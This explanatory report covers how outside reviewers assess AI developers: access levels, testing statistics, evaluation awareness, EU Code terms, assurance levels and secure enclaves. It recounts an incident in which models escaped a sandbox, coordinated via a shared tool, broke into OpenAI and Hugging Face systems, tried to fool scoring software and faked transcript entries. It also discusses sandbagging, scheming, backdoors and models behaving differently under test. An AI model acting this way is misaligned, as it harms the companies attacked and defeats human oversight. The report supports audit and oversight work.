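# How outside reviewers of AI stay capable when the developer controls the information

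## What outside reviewers need to know and what the developer controls

An outside reviewer of AI is a person or body, private or governmental, that assesses an AI company's models or safety claims without being part of the company. The company that trains a model, called the developer, does most of the safety testing itself and has an interest in the result, so outside review provides a second opinion. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes the two as complementary because internal teams know their own systems deeply, while outsiders bring independence, specialized skills and a fresh perspective. But outsiders get almost all of their facts from the developer. It has the model, the records and the staff who remember what happened, and it mostly shares access to them voluntarily.

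Five reviewers come up again and again:

- METR, a nonprofit that separated from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, measures how much models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds open tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them.
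- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and studies their risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### Where the information arises

While training a model, the developer's software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months, and staff save versions of the model along the way, called checkpoints. In the later part of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards some of the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely. Besides the checkpoints, training leaves behind example data, tasks and scoring rules, transcripts of the attempts, and records of staff decisions about what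 looked wrong and what to change.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests that trail may deserve as much scrutiny as the data. For example, staff who notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning might train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer has come close to training the model on how its reasoning looks, and clean reasoning is then much weaker evidence. An outsider with only the finished model is unlikely to discover this. Apollo Research also thinks scheming is likely easier to detect partway through training than in the final checkpoint, though it admits great uncertainty.

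Next the developer's own staff start using the model, often well before the public can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expected in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced future systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. The information at this stage consists of activity logs, alerts from monitoring software and whatever employees notice. Apollo Research has pointed out that employees may discover a capability by using the model at work, before anyone has assessed it systematically.

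Outside testers have usually come in during formal safety testing, which tends to happen close to release. The developer runs its own tests and keeps the results. The outside testers get something near the final checkpoint, and their access can range from sending inputs and reading outputs to inspecting the weights. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting days where they used to get weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap, with other testers. Some models can also tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so good behavior in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

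After release, anyone can question the model, so the developer's advantage shrinks a little. But the developer still has the usage logs and misuse reports, and it keeps changing the product. The UK AISI says that new tools, specialized retraining and longer inputs could require new tests, since the model in use may no longer match the one testers saw. Everything in this history apart from the model itself (training data, source code, logs, internal test results) is called outside-the-box information.

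### Testing, checking an argument, investigating

What a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone testing a model produces new evidence about it, and for that they need the model, enough computing power and enough time. METR did this kind of work when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluation it summarized in June 2026 under the heading of predeployment testing.

Reviewing a developer's written safety argument is closer to refereeing a paper. The developer explains why it believes the risk is acceptable, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that. METR did this in October and November 2026 for two sections of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". He doubts that one organization needs to do both, because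 the skills seem so different. He also expects third parties to generate only a small share of the relevant facts in the most dangerous period. If he is right, reviewers of safety arguments will mostly be reading the developer's own account.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer should be able to state with confidence that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that staff would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. A tester with the finished model can investigate the claim about test results directly. Reviewers also need reward signals and transcripts to assess the claim about training, logs to assess the claim about internal use, and knowledge of how the developer's monitoring works to judge whether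 staff would detect an attempt.

Reviewers investigating an incident have to reconstruct it from records that may be incomplete and from the accounts of staff who were there. The best-documented example so far is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' skill at attacking software, with its usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of their isolated test environment, used a shared internal tool as a message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, each a separate running copy of a model with its own task. About 700 of them joined the attack.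 About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The trouble had started much earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand the agents' messages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the next day its staff traced the attack to their own models.

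METR published its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation on June 26. By then, agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving each other messages for about six weeks, and METR had not been testing the model that would drive the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that nobody could have caught the incident by testing a final checkpoint. That seems plainly correct in this case, because the main model had no release that would have prompted such a test, and the harm occurred during internal testing. It is less clear that an outsider with access in May would have done better, since OpenAI's own staff saw early signs and did not act on what they meant.

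### Three gaps in what a reviewer knows

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the models' behavior. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received enough information to correct OpenAI's early account, which described models breaking in to obtain the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. The reviewers still had different kinds of gaps in their knowledge.

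The reviewers knew about some information they could not see. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Access would solve this problem, and either the developer can grant it or a law can require it. Without access, a reviewer has to decide how to treat the missing information. Assuming the worst gives developers a reason to disclose, but it also makes the review easier to dismiss. Buck Shlegeris recalls that when the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. If the reviewer makes a best guess instead, a developer can benefit from hiding bad information.

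A right to receive whatever one asks for does not help with facts the reviewer does not know exist. For their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that the set was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 more, with some overlap, by including any run from the attack period whose transcript mentioned the message board's location. METR did not learn until the third visit that a word it had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. It helps to give reviewers data that nobody has selected in advance, to let them talk with staff who may wander off the question, and to require developers to report what goes wrong. METR (2026) drew its list of agent incidents partly from cases that companies had reported to it privately, so the list's completeness depends partly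 on how candid those companies were. The same reasoning favors embedded reviewers, who are outsiders working on the developer's premises or systems for a set period. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leading developers agreed in September 2026 to admit such reviewers.

Reviewers are also told facts they cannot check. OpenAI gave a formal statement, called a company attestation, that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. Reading more of the same transcripts would not settle whether the attestation was true. A reviewer would need a second source, or a penalty for false statements heavy enough to give some reason to trust the developer's word. The investigators improvised a second source by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one.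 They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This was a good check against careless omission but a weaker one against deliberate omission, since both sets of records came from OpenAI. They had a better second source on one point, because Hugging Face reported from its own systems that it cut the agents off on July 13, the date OpenAI had chosen as the end of the inquiry.

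An honest attestation can also cover a false record. Agents had faked small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, so OpenAI could truthfully attest that its staff had removed nothing and still hand over a log of commands that never ran.

### What the developer decides

The width of each gap depends on choices that the developer makes before and during a review.

The developer chooses which version of the model reviewers use. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read, and its safety filters interfered with the work until OpenAI supplied a version without them. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack they were using it to investigate. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis, though METR caught no instance of this.

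The developer decides how much time reviewers get and how fast they can work. OpenAI first planned to host the reviewers on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It also raised the cap on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute and provided free use that METR valued at roughly $400,000. These terms were generous, but OpenAI could have refused them.

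The developer decides which documents and staff a reviewer may consult, and in an investigation it can also shape the questions. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Their agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed earlier, and OpenAI added the other. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the formal window, June 26 to July 13. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained to OpenAI that it had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The complaint is nearly accurate, because although the formal window was longer, virtually all the transcripts METR read came from July 7 or later.

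The developer also picks the reviewer. When companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. METR takes no payment for such assessments, but it disclosed that it wanted to avoid discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. Buck Shlegeris says Redwood is less exposed to this pressure because it depends little on official relationships with developers. Even without bad faith, reviewers can slowly adopt the outlook of those they review, a drift that scholars of regulation call capture.

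Finally, the developer can limit what the public reads. OpenAI had a contractual right to redact non-public information from the report, although it agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. The private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents, and METR described the instructions only in outline. When a congressman asked for the logs, OpenAI pointed to its publications and to the METR and Redwood assessment. Representative Casar's office called this response insufficient. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done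 so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine it without that consent.

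## Levels of access to a model and what each can show

A developer's most basic decision in a review is how much of the model the reviewer can access. Testers have usually had black-box access, which lets them send text to the model and read its output. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders also need the model's internals (white-box access) and the records of how the developer built and tested it (outside-the-box access). Researchers have largely accepted this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also describes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those that exist. The consensus is a little less independent than it sounds, since Casper, who led the 2024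 paper, also co-wrote the two main access frameworks of January 2026.

One of those frameworks, from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), covers tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. It treats model access, information about the model, and time separately. Model access runs from black-box through grey-box to white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, a grey-box investigator has the logs and instructions of a system in use but none of the model's internals, which is close to the reverse of what Charnock and colleagues mean. A promise of "grey-box access" is therefore unclear until the developer lists what the reviewer will get.

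### Black-box access

A black-box tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count several additional kinds of access as black-box because none of them exposes the model's internals. These are access to earlier checkpoints, the raw text of the model's reasoning, a switch that turns off the safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

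If the ordinary version of a model declines to help design a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that prompt but very little about what the model knows. A helpful-only version shows more of what the model knows. Because it differs from the model the public gets, it is better evidence of ability than of how the released model tends to behave. Raw reasoning text helps a tester distinguish real inability from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside organizations received the reasoning text and used it to identify cases of sandbagging or scheming that they might not have found otherwise.

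Time and rate limits matter as much as the extras. Testing an AI agent means building software that gives the model tools, running tasks that may take hours, and rerunning any that failed because of a bug. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. A cap on queries has a similar effect, because a tester with a month and a low cap may complete no more runs than one with a week and no cap.

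Black-box testers also struggle to find backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. Black-box testers also have to trust that the answers come from the model under review. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this problem by simulating a dishonest developer. The study trained 1,500 small classifiers, and the simulated developer sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flipped but still looked plausible. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, that tried to detect the swaps. When it saw only the final answers, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it got, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With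 the classifier's raw score and all its internal layers, it averaged roughly 0.7. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, so these figures can't be applied to large language models. But the basic difficulty carries over, because plausible answers alone don't show where they came from.

Black-box access is the least risky kind for the developer, but outsiders have used ordinary connections to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations of a model. If a tester misused a helpful-only version or lost control of the login, an attacker could gain a very capable assistant.

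### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 independent queries and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each query, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent. For *n* queries, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. For 10,000 queries, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

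If people use the model 10 million times a day, that bound still allows 3,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take about 30 million clean queries. A model that fails once in a million uses, or ten times a day at this volume, would pass the 10,000-query test about 99 percent of the time. How bad this is depends on the failure. A company can tolerate 3,000 clumsy answers a day, but a single successful attempt by an agent to disable its monitoring might be too many.

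The calculation also generously assumes that the queries are independent and that the tester recognizes every failure. A set of 10,000 rewordings of 50 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 50 queries, which would put the bound near 6 percent. If the grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

The most doubtful assumption is that test inputs resemble real ones. The bound applies only to the kind of inputs the tester drew from. Suppose 1 percent of real use involves a situation that never comes up in the tests, such as a very long session with access to a company's email, and the model fails in 10 percent of those cases. That makes 10,000 failures a day, more than three times the supposed maximum, and testing would reveal none of them even after a billion queries. Testers can also write prompts they expect to cause failures. This finds problems much faster than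 random sampling, but when it finds none, testers can't use that result to calculate a maximum failure rate.

### Grey-box access

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A black-box tester sees only the pick. Grey-box access can include the probabilities (usually as logarithms, called log-probabilities) or the raw scores used to compute them, called logits. These let a tester measure the chance of some rare outputs without drawing thousands of samples. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its answer with "Yes", a tester would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, but can read the probability directly from the log-probabilities. This method works well for short answers and much less well for an agent's long chain of actions, because the tester would have to add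 up the probabilities of far too many possible paths.

Grey-box access may also include some activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes, and permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so it gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers can modify. But permission alone may not be enough. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model itself to estimate the worst misuse and invited outsiders to review its methods and results. It did so because, it said, such experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major labs. The reviewers got OpenAI to change its fine-tuning process, but they did not run an experiment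 of their own.

A grey-box tester still sees only what the developer's interface returns. The developer risks giving away design secrets, since outsiders can work out some of a model's dimensions from log-probabilities. Attackers could also use a tester's fine-tuning data or notes on getting past the filters if these leaked.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much partial access to a model's internals helps with lie detection, using four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With only the text of the replies, their probes scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Using 3,000 transcripts without internals gave a slightly lower score (0.90) than using 100 transcripts with one layer (0.92). Other tasks needed different access. The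 layer closest to the input also helped in spotting swapped answers, while access to internals barely mattered for measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, where more queries helped most. A developer could fairly cite the lie-detection results as a reason to offer one layer and keep the rest, but the right amount of access depends on what the reviewer is trying to find out, and a reviewer who does not yet know cannot specify it in advance.

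### White-box access

With white-box access, testers can see and change all of the model's activations. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the computation would affect the output, to search for harmful inputs with much less trial and error. They can alter the model's internal state to see what behavior results, and fine-tune the model toward any goal. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which attacks of this kind uncovered behavior that input-output testing had missed. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar result from an "auditing game" in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team with only ordinary access to the model did not. Because the first team also had the training data, the comparison doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

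The developer can provide all of this access without handing over a copy of the model, because the tester can send requests to software on the developer's servers or work on its premises. But access to activations and gradients makes it easier for a dishonest tester to reconstruct parts of the model, in some cases even its weights, and this is the main reason developers give for refusing it.

A reviewer with full white-box access to one model can still have a very incomplete picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from an accurate study of a part. A developer keeps many versions of its models, and the riskiest may be an internal one with broad permissions. A model can also become more dangerous overnight, with no change to its weights, if staff connect a new tool or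 relax a filter.

### Outside-the-box information

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might need into four groups: training data, how the developer runs the model, its internal test results, and its safety measures. For each group they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For internal tests, minimal disclosure is a set of assertions, possibly just yes-or-no answers. OpenAI gave METR this kind of assurance in 2025, when it said that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict its own. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Comprehensive disclosure adds full reports and transcripts, which a reviewer needs to notice that a low score came from a badly run test.

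This kind of information helps with questions that testing the model can't answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. For this assessment, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Testing the model would not have shown whether that evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions.

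The developer selects and often writes the material reviewers see, so even a thoroughly informed reviewer can be wrong. By sharing this material, the developer risks exposing training methods that competitors would like to copy, and internal transcripts may contain dangerous biological detail. Reviewers who work for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another, because a backdoor may be very hard to find by sending prompts, even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues are more optimistic. In one of their four language models, more transcripts made up for the missing layers. But they did not vary documents, logs or interviews, so their experiments cannot show whether a developer could fairly offer those in place of model access.

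### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness makes the sampling problem worse. Testers can ordinarily hope to close the gap between test inputs and real ones by making the tests more varied. But if the model behaves differently because it has detected a test, more queries that it can recognize as tests only add misleading evidence.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing organization AVERI, concludes that outside testers need access to activations because models can recognize tests and do not always mention it. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8 percent of the time, while tools that read its activations found signs of awareness 6.5 percent of the time. Independent work on open models supports the premise that models can recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness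 in Language Models* (2026), simple probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer, which is well above guessing but far from reliable.

Apollo Research's second premise is that recognizing a test changes what the model does. The best evidence it has for this is an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. This is good evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. Other findings support the premise less strongly. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) found only a limited effect on models' behavior when they say they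 are being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) checked whether 25 models comply with requests at different rates depending on whether they appear to be under observation, and found a gap above 1 percent in only five. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which draws on experiments with 37 open models, warns against treating evaluation awareness as a single thing.

Apollo Research says testers must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The evidence doesn't show that this is true of all models, but the assumption is more defensible as a rule for deciding whether to trust a reassuring result, because a black-box tester usually can't tell whether the model being tested is affected.

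The case for white-box access as a fix is mixed. The o3 experiment needed permission to edit the model's reasoning text, which an ordinary connection does not allow, but it did not need activations. A developer could therefore offer an editing interface and keep the internals closed. Reading activations for signs of deception is difficult, especially for a reviewer worried about an unfamiliar kind. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned from and only 0.67 on new types. For one new type, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data generally made performance on new types slightly worse, and for some types so did more access, probably because the probes were fitting details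 of the lies they had already seen.

Steering looks more promising than probing because it tests for a change in behavior, which is easier to interpret than a probe's score. The tester suppresses the pattern of activations associated with being tested and checks whether the model starts to behave worse. Anthropic did this with its models Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behavior. But changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so a tester would want to compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. If the behavior doesn't change, the tester may have suppressed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

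Deeper access also creates practical problems. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to need experienced staff to set up safeguards and supervise visitors, and a developer may have no such staff, or none free. Full examinations of models with hundreds of billions of weights take a lot of computing power. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) reported that a flaw in one of its applications had left a system open to the internet for several days. An attacker obtained a key to METR's account for public models and used the stolen credentials for three weeks. The key gave access to nothing secret, but a developer reading that report might hesitate to issue a more powerful one.

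Perhaps Apollo Research's most persuasive proposal is that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own safety tests relied on, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. Anthropic used steering to test Mythos Preview, so an outsider who cannot steer the model has to take that part of the safety case on trust. The weaknesses of interpretability tools are a reason to be cautious about outside testers' results, but they apply equally to the developer's own results, which someone ought to check.

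### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code says that teams testing a model should have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning text and the version with the fewest safety measures. The teams should also have relevant training data, past test results, computing power and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Independent outside testers should receive adequate resources on the same terms.

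So a good deal depends on the word "appropriate". The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards:

- **Access Level 1**, their reading of best practice, combines black-box access (with checkpoints, reasoning text, a helpful-only version and switchable filters) with mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
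- **Access Level 2**, their reading of the state of the art, adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the software picks tokens, and more detail on the developer's own tests. It might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
- **Access Level 3**, which they place beyond the state of the art, adds full white-box access, detailed training data information, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the test results.

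They think developers could provide Level 2 today, and they stress that meeting best practice does not guarantee compliance with the Code.

Their decision to place white-box access beyond the state of the art is open to challenge. They did so because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. But the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and researchers were already using activations to study evaluation awareness. On that wording, Apollo Research has the better argument when it asks regulators to count activations as part of the standard. The definition of best practice is weak for a different reason: it refers to what developers themselves accept as the best methods. If all developers gave outsiders very little access, that could become the benchmark.

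A developer may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified testers, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. After release, the developer should give some independent testers free access to the model's most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures, along with the reasoning text of both where available.

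### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues start instead with how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the whole company, and model access is only one factor. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What an audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
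| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box connection to several versions, reasoning text, logits, switchable filters, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
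| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

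Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor checks samples directly but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 really address the risk that a developer might mislead its reviewers, and in January 2026 the paper described neither as feasible yet. It recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in demand for them.

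Reviews do not always fit a single level. In the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers had transcripts and interviews, as in an AAL-2 audit, but less time than AAL-1 calls for and no access to the main model. Readers could not tell this from a single number, so a published level is informative only if the auditor also lists the access it is based on.

### What reviewers received in 2025 and 2026

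The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers, relying heavily on the companies' own reports. The table gives its findings for the five that reported outside testing, except for the Anthropic test window, which comes from Charnock and colleagues. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest test window |
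|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base version; filters off; early checkpoints | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box with filters off; capped queries | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base version; capped queries | More than 5 weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshot through an ordinary connection | Less than 1 week |
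| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base version; no query limits | Not given |

Every entry is black-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it. They also wrote that no leading developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI's answer of more than five weeks would contradict that, but xAI did not name its testers, so its claim is hard to check. Google did not name its testers either.

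OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and explained how the filters worked and where they were known to be weak, so that the two institutes could attack them more effectively. This was much more access than OpenAI gives by default. It normally gives reviewers access to models intended for the public, and provides deeper access only when a test requires it.

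The clearest advance in 2026 was that outsiders could test developers' most capable internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared these models, including raw reasoning text, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR did not tie the exercise to any product release, so it could examine systems that the public might never see. Such access remained unusual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found in September that most outside evaluations still tested checkpoints remotely, without access to the live systems in which developers use their models, which made it difficult to judge whether the internal safeguards were good enough.

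## Secure rooms, enclaves and instruments for testing secrets

Both developers and reviewers have secrets to protect in a review. If a developer learns the questions on a private test, it can train the model on them, and a good score then means very little. Reviewers can test something in several ways without taking a copy of it, and these differ mainly in what the reviewer still has to take on trust.

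### Supervised rooms and logged connections

The simplest arrangement is a supervised room. The reviewer comes to the developer's premises, leaves their phone outside, works on a computer the developer has set up, and shows any notes to staff before leaving. American courts use much the same method in patent cases, where one side's experts read the other side's source code on a locked-down computer with no internet connection. OpenAI used a version of the supervised room for the Hugging Face investigation.

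A secure room protects the developer quite well. But the developer owns the computer, so the reviewer can't easily tell whether it holds the right model or the complete files, and staff may be able to see every prompt the reviewer tries. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". The Hugging Face investigation has since shown that it is feasible, at least on a small scale.

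The alternative they concentrate on is remote access, in which software on the developer's servers carries out permitted requests and logs them all. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access if the reviewer can run almost any analysis that way. They group the technical protections under five headings:

- **Input privacy:** neither side sees the other's secret material.
- **Output privacy:** the results do not give that material away.
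- **Input verification:** the material is what its owner claims it is.
- **Output verification:** the results really came from the agreed computation.
- **Flow governance:** the parties control who can use the information and how.

An ordinary logged connection provides only part of this. It keeps the weights from the reviewer, but the developer can read the reviewer's questions, and the reviewer cannot verify the model or the answers.

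Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the developer's worries in more detail. Their report for RUSI, a British defense think tank, drew on three workshops and 39 experts. It includes a matrix that crosses six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, with seven risks:

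- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that outlasts the review

The report rates the severity of each combination. It then lists technical, procedural and contractual protections and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

This is more useful than a general appeal to security, because a developer that refuses a particular kind of access can be asked which risk it has in mind and why the listed protection would not be enough. The ratings are only indicative, since they come from expert discussion rather than from counting incidents. The matrix rates only the dangers of granting access, so anyone using it to make a decision also needs an account of what reviewers would miss without that access. The report covers private evaluators and researchers but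 not government regulators. Google supported the project.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator or user cannot read. It can keep both sides' secrets at once. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure with roughly these steps:

1. Each side provides a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. The reviewer writes the test code using the mock versions.
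2. Both sides read the code, along with rules about what may go in and who may see the results, and sign their approval.
3. The enclave starts. The hardware takes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the startup code to the test program, and signs it with a key held in the chip. This signed statement is the hardware attestation. Each side checks, through an attestation service, that the fingerprints match the code it approved.
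4. The developer sends the model and the reviewer sends the private test, both encrypted.
5. The code runs, the results go to the people named in the rules, and the enclave shuts down and erases what is left.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. So if the hardware is sound, the reviewer has good evidence that the agreed program ran unaltered.

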